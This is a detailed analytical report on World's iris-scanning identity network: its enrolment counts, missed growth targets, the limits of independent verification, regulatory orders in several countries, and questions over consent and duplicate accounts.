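# World's user numbers and its record as identity infrastructure

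## What is World, and how many people does it say have joined?

World is a project that scans people's irises and gives each person a digital credential, the World ID, meant to prove that its holder is a human who has enrolled only once. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, conceived it with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania. It launched as Worldcoin on 24 July 2023 and was renamed World in October 2024. On the third anniversary of the launch, World Foundation (2026) reported that more than 39 million people had joined and that more than 18 million had been scanned by an Orb, the device that photographs irises.

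Two organisations run the project. Tools for Humanity, a for-profit company that the three founders set up in 2019, develops the Orb and most of the software. World Foundation, a non-profit, oversees the network and sells its cryptocurrency token, WLD. The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026) counts about $240 million in venture equity raised by the company and about $252.5 million raised from token sales by the foundation and its related entities. Nearly every user figure below comes from one of these two organisations, and some reach the public through investors who hold WLD and stand to gain if the network grows.

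World's founders want to address a weakness of online services. Accounts cost almost nothing to open, so one person can open thousands and pose as a crowd, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Better AI makes each of those accounts more convincing. World Foundation expects this to harm dating apps, online votes, video calls and advertising that charges for genuine views. The proposed remedy is proof of personhood, which means any method of showing that an account belongs to one real person who has no other such account. Tiago Sada, chief product officer at Tools for Humanity, described a modest version of the idea in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), saying World ID should work more like a replacement for the CAPTCHA than like a traditional identity system.

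In a press release from Eightco (2025), a Nasdaq-listed company that buys and holds WLD, Altman recalled that the founders had also wanted a network through which people, and eventually AI systems, could exchange value. Uniqueness matters to that plan as much as to the fight against bots, because giving a token to every human requires knowing that nobody collects twice.

### What happens at an Orb

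To enrol, a person installs World App, and the phone generates a pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private. Biometric Update's *World ID changing the world or sci fi dystopia* describes the 2023 design, in which the Orb later links the public key to the person's iris code.

The newcomer then visits an Orb, which photographs the face and both eyes. Software on the device uses readings from visible-light and infrared sensors to judge whether a living person is present, a test called a liveness check. Dock's *Inside World ID how proof of human works video and takeaways*, a software vendor's notes on a talk about World ID, also records that the company behind World built its own hardware because it wanted a camera that would be harder to compromise and would sign its output, so that the rest of the system could trust where an image came from.

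Next, the Orb turns the texture of the irises into a string of bits called the iris code. The speaker at the talk gave two reasons for choosing irises: they carry a lot of information, and people don't leave them on everything they touch, as they do fingerprints and DNA. World compares the new code with the codes from all earlier enrolments. Freethink's *How proof-of-human tech could save the internet* explains that the person receives a World ID if there is no match. A match means the person has already enrolled, so they don't get a second ID.

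The project's older white paper, which survives as World DAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale*, calls this comparison deduplication and treats it as the hardest part of the design. A false match turns away an honest newcomer, a risk that grows with the database because each new code is compared with more existing ones. The system can also miss a match and give one person two credentials, which it exists to prevent.

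World says it protects the iris codes with multi-party computation, in which several parties each hold a meaningless fragment of the data and can compare codes together without any of them seeing a whole one. According to the description World supplied for Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb encrypts the photographs, sends them to the person's phone and then deletes its own copies. The phone also stores the credential. When a website or app requests it, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the holder is one of the verified people without revealing which one.

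The Block's *Sam Altman's World project passes 10 million human verifications* (2025) reported that people who accept the scan and sign up receive WLD tokens, though the offer has varied by country. A copy of the Tools for Humanity website stored on 30 May 2026 shows 932,131,422 tokens distributed and 18,038,855 "unique humans", World's other name for verified humans. If all those tokens went to verified people, each received an average of about 52 WLD, worth about $19 at the July 2026 price of $0.37. The price has changed a lot, so the value on the day of the scan could have been quite different. The payment gives people a reason to enrol that is unrelated to wanting a proof of personhood.

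A person can have a World ID without an Orb scan. In April 2026, Axios described three tiers of check (a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan) and noted that each service decides which tier it requires. World kept the distinction when it released a separate World ID app in more than 150 countries in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), only the "Proof of Human" requires an Orb. Users who have never visited one can present a "Proof of Presence", based on a quick phone check, or a "Proof of Attributes", which confirms details such as age from government credentials.

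### The three counts

World reports three totals, and a different event adds one to each.

The number of *app users* rises when somebody joins through World App, with or without a scan. Sources describe joining slightly differently. In January 2025, The Block referred to people who had downloaded the app, and *World update 2 months later* (2025), by the crypto research firm Delphi Digital, compared "app downloads" with completed verifications. World Foundation now refers to people who have "joined World Network". By any of these descriptions, the total is cumulative and doesn't show how many people still open the app.

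The number of *verified humans* rises when an Orb completes an enrolment and the comparison finds no earlier match. If deduplication works, each person is counted only once. Press reports sometimes use the label imprecisely. Axios wrote in April 2026 that about 17.9 million people had "signed up for World ID", which could include people who had only submitted a selfie, but the number fits the series for Orb scans and is less than half the number of app users.

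The number of *World ID proofs* rises each time a person uses the credential to show a service that they are human, so one person can add hundreds. TechIntelPro's *World ID Scales Proof of Human Across Digital Platforms in AI Era* (2026) gave the total as more than 450 million in April 2026, and World Foundation gave it as more than 475 million in July. The July total averages about 26 uses over three years for each of the 18 million verified humans. The average doesn't show how unevenly people use the credential or what they use it for.

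### The reported figures

World tends to publish its totals when one of them passes a round number. Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks* reports that World marked the January 2025 milestone with a brief video whose only text thanked 10 million verified humans. Figures between milestones come from scattered sources. Digital Money Box's *Sam Altman's World raises $135M from Andreessen, Bain, to expand network* gives one from a May 2025 funding announcement, and Crowdfund Insider's *World Network Makes Italian Market Debut After Making Steady Progress* gives the totals for the end of that year.

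The most detailed figures for autumn 2025 come from Eightco, which is far from neutral. World Foundation is one of its investors, and Eightco (2026) reported holding nearly 302 million WLD, about 8 percent of the tokens in circulation. Its release of 29 September 2025 counted 16.9 million verified humans, and a week later Eightco (2025) reported that the network had passed 17 million.

| Date | Verified humans | App users | Reported by |
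|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | about 2 million | not given | press reports before the launch |
| 10 January 2025 | over 10 million | over 20 million | The Block |
| May 2025 | over 12.5 million | 26.7 million | Digital Money Box (verified); Delphi Digital (app) |
| 28 July 2025 | about 14.7 million* | 30.9 million | Delphi Digital |
| 8 September 2025 | about 15.0 million* | not given | Eightco |
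| 29 September 2025 | 16.9 million | not given | Eightco |
| 7 October 2025 | over 17 million | not given | Eightco |
| End of 2025 | over 17 million | nearly 38 million | Crowdfund Insider |
| 17 April 2026 | about 17.9 million | not given | Axios |
| 30 May 2026 | 18,038,855 | not given | Tools for Humanity |
| 24 July 2026 | over 18 million | over 39 million | World Foundation |

*These figures are calculated from reported increases. Delphi Digital reported a rise of about 1.8 million, or 14 percent, since 18 May, and Eightco reported a rise of 1.9 million between 8 and 29 September.

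The July 2026 totals are the latest in the series, and EconoTimes' report on the October app release has no newer totals. Axios, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the share from North America, World's home market, at roughly 1.1 million people, or about 6 percent of the April 2026 total.

### How fast the count has grown

The number of verified humans grew by about 0.4 million a month from May 2023 to January 2025. The pace then doubled to about 0.8 million a month, as World added about 6.9 million people between 10 January and 29 September 2025. In the next ten months it added little more than 1 million, or roughly 0.1 million a month.

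Rounding barely affects the 2025 rate, because World announced the 10 million mark as it passed it and Eightco gave the September total to one decimal place. It affects the estimate of the slowdown much more, because "over 18 million" could mean anything from 18.0 to almost 19 million. The gain since late September could therefore be between 1.1 and 2.1 million, or 0.11 to 0.21 million a month.

The Tools for Humanity website gave an exact figure of 18,038,855 on 30 May 2026. If the network had already passed 17 million by 7 October 2025, it gained at most 1.04 million people in nearly eight months, or less than 0.14 million a month. (The rate would be slightly higher if the website was running some days behind.) At that pace, the true total in late July would have been around 18.3 million. Growth therefore fell to about a sixth of its earlier rate, and rounding does not explain the slowdown.

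Eightco's figures show World gaining 1.9 million verified humans in the three weeks to 29 September 2025. That is about 90,000 people a day, and more than a quarter of everything World added between January and the end of September. Part of this surge may come from the starting figure. Delphi Digital's numbers imply about 14.7 million verified humans on 28 July, after two months of growth at nearly 0.8 million a month. For the total to have been only 15.0 million on 8 September, growth would have had to drop sharply in August and then jump. More likely, Eightco measured from a round 15 million that World had passed some weeks earlier. From 28 July to 29 September, growth averaged about 1.1 million a month, which is still the fastest in the table but well below Eightco's three-week rate.

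Delphi Digital projected that World would have more than 18 million verified humans by the end of 2025 if that summer's growth continued, but World reached that number only in the spring of 2026. An undated Tools for Humanity job advertisement, *Software engineer full stack*, cites more than 17 million verified people and "over 350,000 verifications each week". At that rate, World would have grown from 17 to 18 million in about three weeks, but it took more than six months. Either the weekly figure dates from the peak in autumn 2025, or it includes something besides first-time enrolments.

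The reason growth fell so abruptly is harder to establish. World Foundation says it planned to shift its emphasis in 2026 from building the network to getting services to use it. Regulators also intervened at about the time growth fell. The Philippines' privacy commission ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting data in October 2025, and in November Thailand's data protection committee ordered a halt to scans and the deletion of data from 1.2 million people. The timing suggests these orders may have contributed, but worldwide totals cannot show how many enrolments World lost in either country.

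If World also removed the 1.2 million people covered by the Thai order from its total, more people joined than the net gain suggests. Adding them back would raise the rate after early October to about 0.3 million a month, still well under half the rate of the preceding months.

### The share of app users who have had a scan

In January 2025, 10 million of World's 20 million app users, or half, had been verified by an Orb. The share was about 47 or 48 percent by late July 2025 and about 46 percent by July 2026. Because the counts are rounded, the latest share could be as low as 45 percent (18.04 million verified humans out of 40 million app users) or as high as 49 percent (19 million out of 39 million). The decline since mid-2025 may therefore be smaller than it looks, or there may have been none.

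Between January 2025 and July 2026, World gained about 19 million app users and about 8 million verified humans, or roughly 42 new scans for every 100 new app users. App sign-ups ran at about 1.4 million a month from late July to the end of 2025, well after Orb enrolments had begun to slow, then fell to somewhere between 0.15 and 0.4 million a month in the first half of 2026. More than 20 million people have joined through the app without completing an Orb scan, so World has no iris evidence that they are unique.

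## How do the numbers compare with the company's goals?

World's founders want to enrol every person on Earth, and since 2021 they and their investors have given dates for reaching parts of that total. The network has missed each of those worldwide targets by at least 60 percent.

### Targets for people

The most quoted goal, one billion people by 2023, began as a projection. When the project was announced in October 2021, VentureBeat reported that more than a billion people would join within two years if sign-ups and Orb deliveries went as expected. Operators were then testing about 30 Orbs and enrolling around 700 people a week on each. The company expected to distribute more than 4,000 Orbs a month after an initial phase. If the fleet grew by 4,000 a month and every Orb kept up that enrolment rate, the total would pass a billion in about 13 months, well within the projected two years.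 Within days of the announcement, *A new cryptocurrency called worldcoin wants to scan 1 billion people's iris* (Lee, 2021) presented the billion as the team's goal for 2023, without the conditions.

According to nft now, World had about two million users when the token launched in July 2023, and Blania told Fortune that he hoped for two billion by the end of that year, double the earlier goal of one billion. The verified total had reached only 6 million by July 2024, according to Protos' *World Network is still 988 million sign-ups short* (2025). At the end of 2023, it was therefore at most 0.6 percent of one billion, or 0.3 percent of two billion.

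Blania set the next targets privately, at a January staff meeting. Business Insider reported on a recording of it in November 2025, and Particle.news' *Tools for Humanity CEO Pushes 'Mission-Only' Culture as Orb Targets Lag* lists the targets as 3,000 more Orbs, 30 million verifications by the end of the quarter, 100 million by the end of the year and eventually one billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman's eye-scanning orb startup says employees should only care about work*, also dates the meeting to January, which means January 2025 because the article appeared that November. World had 10,247,382 verified humans that month, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World Network Reports Over 22M People Onboard, Over 10.2M Verified Humans* (2025). If Blania meant the quarter then under way, he was asking for almost 20 million more in under three months, nearly twice as many as World had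 verified so far. By March the total was 11.64 million.

By May 2025 World's target for the end of the year had halved to 50 million, the figure given in TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now*. Blania admitted to the magazine that progress was well behind schedule. To reach the target, World needed to add about 5 million people a month, roughly six times its rate at the time. In November, Business Insider put the total at 17.5 million, about a third of the target.

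In September 2025, Eightco, the listed company that holds WLD, announced a goal of 100 million users within twelve months and 8 billion eventually. The first figure repeated an earlier target with a later deadline. It probably came from the company behind World, since Gizmodo's *Sam Altman's Creepy Orb Startup Has Only Scanned 2 Percent* cites a New York Post report from the same month in which unnamed sources described the same hope. Eightco's chairman, Dan Ives, also argued in the release that WLD should be worth $20 to $30, but six months later World Foundation sold tokens at an average of 27 cents.

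| Target | When set | Who set it | Result | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion by 2023 | October 2021 | Worldcoin, as a projection | at most 6 million | under 1% |
| 2 billion by end of 2023 | July 2023 | Blania | at most 6 million | under 1% |
| 30 million by end of quarter | January 2025 | Blania, to staff | 11.6 million in March 2025 | 39% |
| 100 million by end of 2025 | January 2025 | Blania, to staff | about 17.5 million | 18% |
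| 50 million by end of 2025 | by May 2025 | Tools for Humanity | about 17.5 million | 35% |
| 100 million by late September 2026 | September 2025 | Eightco | over 18 million in July 2026 | 18% |
| 1 billion, no date | January 2025 | Blania, to staff | over 18 million in July 2026 | 1.8% |
| Every human, no date | since 2021 | the founders | over 18 million in July 2026 | 0.2% |

Protos calculated in March 2025 that World would need about 117 years to reach a billion people at its recent pace of 705,000 a month. The remaining 982 million would take about 102 years at the 2025 pace of 0.8 million a month, and more than 800 years at the 2026 pace of 0.1 million. These estimates are poor forecasts, since they grew eightfold within a year and a single large platform requiring an Orb scan, or another round of bans, could change them again. Over a century, most of the people enrolled today will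 also have died. The calculation does show that World can't reach a billion by carrying on as it is.

### Targets for Orbs and for countries

The hardware plans shrank as well. The 2021 projection was based on 50,000 new Orbs a year. By July 2023 there were roughly 200, and The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin launches token with more than two million sign-ups* reported a plan for around 1,500 by the end of that year. World reached that number about fifteen months late. Protos counted 1,510 active Orbs in March 2025.

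The company later made much bigger promises. TIME reported that 7,500 Orbs would arrive in American cities over the next twelve months, in petrol stations, corner shops and flagship stores. In June 2025 Damien Kieran, the company's chief privacy officer, said that 1,500 Orbs were in circulation worldwide and that the company planned to ship 12,000 more within a year (Solon, 2025).

In March 2026, nine months into that twelve-month period, the network reported roughly 948 active Orbs, according to Particle.news. The active fleet had shrunk by more than a third in a year when World had planned to expand it ninefold. This figure counts active Orbs rather than shipped ones, so World may own many that nobody is using. But even if every active Orb had been in the United States, they would have amounted to 13 percent of the 7,500 promised there.

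The target for South Korea was more realistic. An executive told an audience in Seoul that the company would place 250 Orbs around the country and verify one million Koreans in twelve months, up from about 55,000 so far. Each Orb would have had to enrol about 73 people a week, which is below the 2025 worldwide average of around 120. But the couple of dozen Orbs in Korea since 2023 had each enrolled perhaps 25 people a week, and at that rate 250 Orbs would have enrolled about a third of a million people in twelve months. It isn't possible to tell from World's global totals which of these rates Korea came closer to.

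### Why enrolment fell short

Executives have blamed the supply of Orbs. JBizNews' *Sam Altman-Founded World Network Bottlenecked By Nvidia Chips*, from April 2026, reports an interview in which Trevor Traina, chief business officer at Tools for Humanity, said limited supply was holding the devices back. This was plausible in 2025. In July of that year, Delphi Digital noted that the network had grown without the Orb production it was aiming for, so more Orbs might well have brought in more people.

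A shortage of Orbs doesn't explain the 2026 slowdown well. In 2025, about 1,500 Orbs handled 0.8 million enrolments a month, or about 120 people per Orb each week. In spring 2026, 948 Orbs handled about 0.1 million a month, or about 25 people per Orb each week. The number of Orbs fell by a factor of 1.6, while the number of people verified per Orb fell by a factor of about five. If customers had been queuing for scarce Orbs, the remaining ones would have been busier. A local shortage can still matter, because people in one country can't easily use an idle Orb in another.

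Having to enrol in person is a more basic obstacle. Gizmodo called it almost impossible for World to reach its goals while people had to turn up and wait for a scan. At least 20 million app users have never completed one, which suggests that the visit puts many people off. But World has required the visit from the start, so the requirement can help explain why the total is low but not why growth collapsed in late 2025.

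The value of the reward did change. Altman modelled the token giveaway on PayPal, which paid early users $10 for joining and $10 for each friend they brought. In spring 2025 a new enrolment earned tokens worth about $42 in San Francisco and $54 in Seoul. A 20-year-old student in Seoul accepted the privacy disclosure without reading it and told TIME that he "just came for the money". Others there said they were crypto enthusiasts who cared more about being early than about the free coins, though a falling token would presumably reduce their interest too. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that WLD was down around 95 percent from its peak by October 2026.

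World can't simply pay people more, because a Kenyan court and the Philippine privacy commission both objected that the payment itself undermined consent. The closures ordered in the Philippines and Thailand came just as growth fell. Of the explanations offered for the slowdown, lost markets and a less valuable reward fit the timing best. Separating their effects would require enrolments by country alongside the token price, which nobody has published.

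The last explanation is that people have had little use for the credential. In 2025 TIME found that few online platforms supported World ID, which left free crypto as the main attraction. By July 2026 the integrations included Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder, according to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026). Yet enrolment was slower in 2026 than before most of those deals. Optional support for World ID may not give a service's users enough reason to go and find an Orb.

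In the recording that Business Insider reviewed, Blania told employees that nothing but the mission should matter to them, and a slide in the San Francisco office said that they worked weekends and were always on call. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer, publicly called the reporting "absolutely correct" and used the occasion to advertise jobs. A spokesperson told Fortune that openness about these values had built a passionate team.

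Seven months later, in June 2026, Business Insider reported that the company was laying off staff. The report came on the day OpenAI announced it had filed to go public. TechSpot wrote that the number of people affected was unknown and that the company was believed to employ more than 500. Mobile ID World's *Tools for Humanity Reportedly Conducting Layoffs as World App Revenue Lags* linked the layoffs to revenue problems.

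### The company's case

World's defenders can point out that the verified total has grown about ninefold since the 2023 launch, which few identity schemes without government backing could match. World missed its original targets, but they were extravagant, and 18 million is not a small number. Sourcery's *Inside Sam Altman's "Proof of Human" Co. 'Tools for Humanity'*, an interview conducted when the count was 17.8 million, reports that Blania considers the figures early relative to the objective.

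Investors are still funding the effort to reach these goals. World Foundation raised $65 million from four buyers in March 2026, partly to manufacture Orbs, and another $52.5 million in July. The investment firm Pantera Capital led the July sale, joined by Bain Capital Crypto, Eightco, Selini Capital and Susquehanna Crypto, and the buyers agreed to hold their tokens for a year. The foundation called the July sale a "first close", and a spokesperson declined to tell The Block whether more sales would follow. The lockup suggests that the buyers expect WLD to hold its value for at least a year. Eightco's purchase is weaker evidence of outside confidence because World Foundation is an investor in Eightco.

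The foundation wants the network to support itself with fees from the applications that use it, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*. This helps explain why World has turned towards business customers. In October 2026 it released a product that marks verified people on Zoom calls and a set of tools for banks, and offered to install Orbs in clients' offices. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) names Bain Capital and VanEck Funds among the firms adopting the technology.

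Office Orbs save staff a trip to enrol, and an employer can give them a reason to do so that is unrelated to the price of WLD. But the early customers were already sympathetic to World. Torpey points out that Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm had both bought WLD, and that World had named no bank as a customer. Enrolling people through employers is also slow. To add one million verified people, World would need a thousand firms that each enrolled a thousand newcomers.

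World's broader argument is that AI will create demand for World ID. Blania told TIME in 2025 that the internet would change drastically within 12 to 24 months, and World Foundation said in July 2026 that the need for World ID was accelerating as AI expanded. Any such acceleration has not shown up in Orb enrolment, which ran at a fraction of its 2025 pace in the first half of 2026.

People are not using the credential more often. The reported total of World ID proofs rose by about 25 million between April and July 2026, or about 8 million a month, compared with an average of 13 million a month since the launch. Because World rounds its totals, the true rate could be nearly twice as high. Even then, use per verified person would be below its three-year average, since the network had far fewer members for most of that time.

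These totals predate the October products, and Blania's 24 months don't end until the spring of 2027. Sada compares the Orb to Apple's fingerprint reader, which people also took time to trust. But services that want to keep out bots can choose a cheaper check, and World now offers one, the phone-based Proof of Presence. Demand for proof that someone is human could therefore rise a lot without taking World from 18 million iris scans to a billion.

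## How far have outsiders been able to check the figures?

On 28 April 2025, the X account of World Chain, the project's blockchain, reported more than 26.1 million "confirmed" World IDs, while World listed 12.35 million unique humans. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* at first said that World had miscounted by 14 million. Tools for Humanity replied that "unique humans" covers only holders with a verified ID, which left 13.75 million people with an ID but no iris scan. Protos accepted this and corrected the article on 5 May.

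The explanation fits the other figures, since 12.35 million is 47 percent of 26.1 million and about half of World's app users had visited an Orb by then. But World had encouraged the mistake by calling the IDs "confirmed" when most of their holders had never been scanned.

Protos also noticed that World listed 824,100 unique humans in the United States, where it did not launch until 30 April 2025. World answered that its Orbs had been "previously available around the country for a 'tour.'" Enrolling 824,100 people in a year would take some 130 Orbs at the 2025 average of about 120 enrolments per Orb per week, or 23 Orbs at the 700 a week that operators reached in the 2021 trials. A year after the launch, the total for all of North America was only about 1.1 million. Either the launch added fewer than 300,000 Americans in its first year, or World assigned people to countries differently in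 the two figures.

Journalists have also confused World's count of app users with its count of verified humans. Rowe (2024), in *Worldcoin, Sam Altman's eye-scanning crypto project, announces its own blockchain*, reported in Fortune that April that 10 million people had "enlisted their eyeballs". Two months later, The Korea Times' *'We don't sell iris information,' says Worldcoin's only Korean employee* (2024) put the number at 5.8 million, and World announced its ten-millionth verified human only in January 2025. Fortune had almost certainly used the number of app users. Anyone comparing its story with the January announcement would have concluded that World had enrolled nobody in nine months, when the verified total had grown by more than 4 million since June alone. Bankless' *World Surpasses 10 Million Human Verifications* avoided the problem by giving both totals.

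### What the blockchain can confirm

World writes part of its enrolment record to a public blockchain, which anyone can examine. After a successful Orb enrolment, World enters the person's public key in a contract, a program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, according to the Bavarian data protection authority's decision on World's handling of iris data (BayLDA, 2025). The iris code stays off the chain. Only people who have passed the Orb get a key there, so the number of keys should follow the verified total, not the larger number of app users.

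Standard Crypto's *World* describes a way to read this record. World adds and removes keys in batches, each with a cryptographic proof. The contract uses separate programs to check registration batches of 100, 600 and 1,200 keys and deletion batches of 10 and 100. Standard Crypto's query gives the number of proofs and their cost, so a headcount would require adding up the keys in each registration batch and subtracting the deleted keys. A result well below World's verified total would suggest that World had overstated it.

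The same sum could not detect keys with no separate person behind them, because on the blockchain a key for a new person looks the same as a key for someone who has enrolled twice, or for nobody. Telling them apart requires the iris codes, which World began storing as separate shares in May 2024. German subsidiaries of Tools for Humanity and the foundation each held one of the two shares of every code, so in that design both parties to every comparison belonged to the project.

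BayLDA's investigation is probably the closest thing to an outside inspection. Its staff visited both subsidiaries in September 2023 and obtained internal documents. But they were investigating data protection and left the security of the Orb for a later stage. When BayLDA issued its decision in December 2024, it had not yet been able to verify the foundation's statement that the old, unsplit iris codes were gone.

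No one appears to have published an independent audit of the user count. TIME reported in 2025 that the Orb is open-source, which lets experts study how it is supposed to check new users. An audit would also have to establish how many people the Orb had checked and how often it was wrong. That would mean confirming that each enrolment in a sample came from a living person and rerunning the iris comparison on the stored shares of iris data.

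### How many people are active

Sada, the product chief, told Rowe in April 2024 that half of all verified users were active each month. The article doesn't define "active". At the time, verified people could claim a new grant of WLD every two weeks, so much of that activity may have been people collecting tokens.

Dune, a website where anyone can query blockchain data, provides an outside measure. In June 2026 Dune's *World Chain* showed 10.11 million transactions in a week and 87,610 active addresses, an address count equal to about half a percent of verified humans. This count is a poor guide to the number of people. Addresses averaged 115 transactions each, far more than most people would make by hand, so some probably belonged to bots or to services that submit transactions for many users at once. People who only show their World ID to a website may not appear in the data.

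The number of transactions may have fallen. Delphi Digital reported 1.95 million a day in July 2025, or nearly 14 million a week. If Dune counts transactions the same way, weekly activity fell by about a quarter in under a year, while the verified total rose by more than a fifth. However, the June figure covers only one week and was 26 percent higher than the previous week's.

World's privacy design also makes it difficult to count active people. According to Tools for Humanity, each use of a World ID produces a code specific to one action, so two services can't identify a shared user by comparing codes. A dating app and a game could each count their own verified members, but nobody could tell from the codes how many people used both.

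### Counts from regulators and courts

Regulators can compel a company to answer questions, and several cases have produced national figures. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner sent staff on ten covert visits to six scanning sites, then entered all six with court warrants. *The Operation of the Worldcoin Project in Hong Kong*, the commissioner's account of the case, gives the number of people scanned as 8,302. Worldcoin confirmed that figure to the investigators, so the count still relies on what the project told them.

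South Korea's data protection commission fined World Foundation and Tools for Humanity 1.104 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Collection and Use of 'Sensitive Information' Iris Codes* (2024). Fintech News Hong Kong reported that 93,463 people in the country had downloaded World App by 6 September 2024 and that 29,991 had used iris authentication. That is about a third, compared with roughly half worldwide. TIME put the number of iris-authenticated users at about 55,000 the following spring. The rise would have required each of the country's couple of dozen Orbs to enrol about 35 people a week, so the two counts are compatible.

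The Kenyan figures are harder to reconcile. *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a legal commentary from CIPIT, reports more than 350,000 registrations within a week of the launch, or 25 percent of Worldcoin's users worldwide. That implies a total of about 1.4 million, when World was claiming two million. In the case itself, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the High Court of Kenya ordered the biometric data destroyed. Thailand's deletion order covered 1.2 million people, by far the largest of these national figures.

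Torpey lists many of the official actions against World, and Biometric Update's *World*, an index of the trade site's coverage, dates several others.

| Place | Date | What the authority required | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024 | Stop operating | Torpey |
| Portugal | March 2024 | Stop collecting data | Torpey |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Stop scanning | PCPD |
| South Korea | September 2024 | Pay a fine and correct its practices | The Asia Business Daily |
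| Bavaria, for Europe | December 2024 | Erase iris data and let users delete theirs | BayLDA |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Stop unlawful scanning and delete the data | High Court of Kenya |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | Suspend operations | Torpey |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Stop processing data | Biometric Update |
| Colombia | October 2025 | Close permanently | Biometric Update |
| Thailand | November 2025 | Stop scanning and delete the data | Biometric Update |

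### Whether deleted people leave the total

World does not appear to have published a rule on whether people still count as verified humans after it deletes their data. The answer could change the latest verified total considerably, because the Kenyan and Thai figures add up to about 1.55 million people, or almost 9 percent of it, assuming that all the Kenyan registrations included a scan.

At first, users could not delete their iris codes. World introduced an "unverify" option in April 2024. *Worldcoin Rolls Out World ID Unverification Feature* (Dolor, 2024) quotes the terms, under which the World ID became invalid on request and World would delete the iris code after six months. The foundation later told BayLDA that the option had been available only from 2 April to 8 May, so it closed before anyone's six months were up. The foundation said it then deleted all whole iris codes, but it kept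 the split shares, which it doesn't regard as personal data.

A year later, TIME reported that a deletion request removed the iris code from the user's phone but left the derived codes on World's servers, so an Orb would still recognise the person. Damien Kieran, the company's chief privacy officer, said that full deletion would let people sell their tokens, delete their data and enrol again for more. BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024) nevertheless promised users an unrestricted right to erasure. The company appealed, and BayLDA was reassessing its decision when TIME published its report.

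Keeping the derived codes prevents double counting, because someone who leaves cannot enrol again as a new person. Full deletion removes that protection, so a Kenyan whose data World has erased could enrol again elsewhere and would be counted twice unless World had subtracted the first enrolment.

Outsiders have seen little proof that the data was deleted. Katiba Institute, one of the groups that brought the Kenyan case, says the country's data commissioner ensured full compliance, but doesn't say how many records were deleted. In Chile, the Supreme Court ordered World in January 2025 to delete the data of a 17-year-old girl whose irises it had scanned without her father's consent. According to Biometric Update, World had already offered a lower court a certificate from Tools for Humanity stating that the data was gone.

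The blockchain could provide better evidence. Standard Crypto describes deletion batches of at most 100 keys each. If World used these, removing the keys of 350,000 Kenyans would take at least 3,500 batches, and removing those of 1.2 million Thais would take at least 12,000. Nobody seems to have published a search of the blockchain for these batches.

The reported totals weakly suggest that World had not subtracted the 1.2 million Thais by the end of 2025, perhaps because it had not yet carried out the order. World had about 17.5 million verified humans in November and still had more than 17 million at the end of the year. If it had subtracted the Thais in between, it would have needed to add at least 0.7 million people elsewhere within weeks, at a time when enrolment was slowing.

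### What a sign-up shows

The rulings on consent matter more for what World's total means than for whether it is accurate. They show why many people enrolled and how little some of them knew about the scan. World may still have correctly counted the people whose consent was invalid, because they did stand in front of an Orb.

The most detailed findings come from Kenya, where the data protection commissioner began asking questions in 2022, more than a year before the token launched. The groups that brought the court case valued the reward at about 7,000 shillings, or $50. The judge held that consent was not free, specific or informed, and described the scheme as "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens". Orb operators had often installed the app and accepted the terms for users. Amnesty International Kenya (2025) said the project had targeted vulnerable communities with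 promises of financial inclusion. The companies replied that taking part was voluntary and informed, and that they had submitted the required privacy risk assessment.

The Philippine privacy commission reached a similar conclusion, ruling that the token rewards amounted to "undue influence" and made consent invalid. World said it would appeal. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found that the privacy notice and consent form were not available in Chinese, and that operators neither explained them nor checked ages. The commissioner also found that the consent form warned that the system might wrongly conclude that someone had already enrolled, but that World gave people no way to report such an error. The number of people who came to an Orb could therefore be slightly higher than the count.

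No court in South Korea had found the payments coercive, and TIME's reporting from there shows a range of motives. In a room above a restaurant outside Seoul, five elderly people waited for a scan while an attendant explained that humans have irises and AI doesn't. A friend had invited one student, who came for the money, and both stood to receive tokens. Cho Jeong-yeon, 75, watched a friend enrol but refused to do so herself because she didn't think the reward was worth giving up part of her identity.

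Noah Kim, a financial controller at Tools for Humanity, told The Korea Times in June 2024 that staff "do not talk about coins at all" internally and cared about World ID instead. But only 16 websites accepted World ID as a login at the time, so most of the 5.8 million people already enrolled could have had little use for it. After South Korea fined it, the company said it had fixed the weaknesses the commission identified, according to The Block's *South Korea fines Worldcoin and Tools For Humanity for data privacy violations* (2024).

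The dispute over recruitment has continued in Latin America. In January 2026 Biometric Update covered a digital rights activist's claim that World's success there rested on dubious grounds, three months after Colombia ordered the project to close. A year earlier, World had told Chilean reporters that its technology guarantees anonymity and complies fully with local law. Neither claim establishes whether anyone enrolled there was counted more than once. Paying for scans gives people a reason to try to enrol twice, so the accuracy of the count depends on how reliably World detects repeat enrolments.

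## Has World ID kept bots and duplicate accounts out?

The public evidence is too limited to show whether World ID has kept bots and duplicate accounts out. It can keep bots out only if a living person stands in front of the Orb, nobody enrols twice, the credential stays with the person who received it, and services that request it see less abuse than before. World's evidence is strongest on duplicate enrolment. Reports about its main deployments include one count of blocked bots, from a single ticket sale, but no bot or fraud rates from before and after World ID was introduced.

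### Whether a living person enrols

Somebody could try to fool an Orb with a printed iris, a patterned contact lens or a screen. In the white paper that World DAO reproduces, World accepts that no biometric system is immune to such tricks and argues that systems should be judged by how much effort an attack takes. That is a fair standard, but World doesn't appear to have published a success rate for attempts to fool the Orb. Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin Orb Security Assessment* (2024) was carried out under a time limit and warns readers not to treat its findings as a comprehensive list of flaws.

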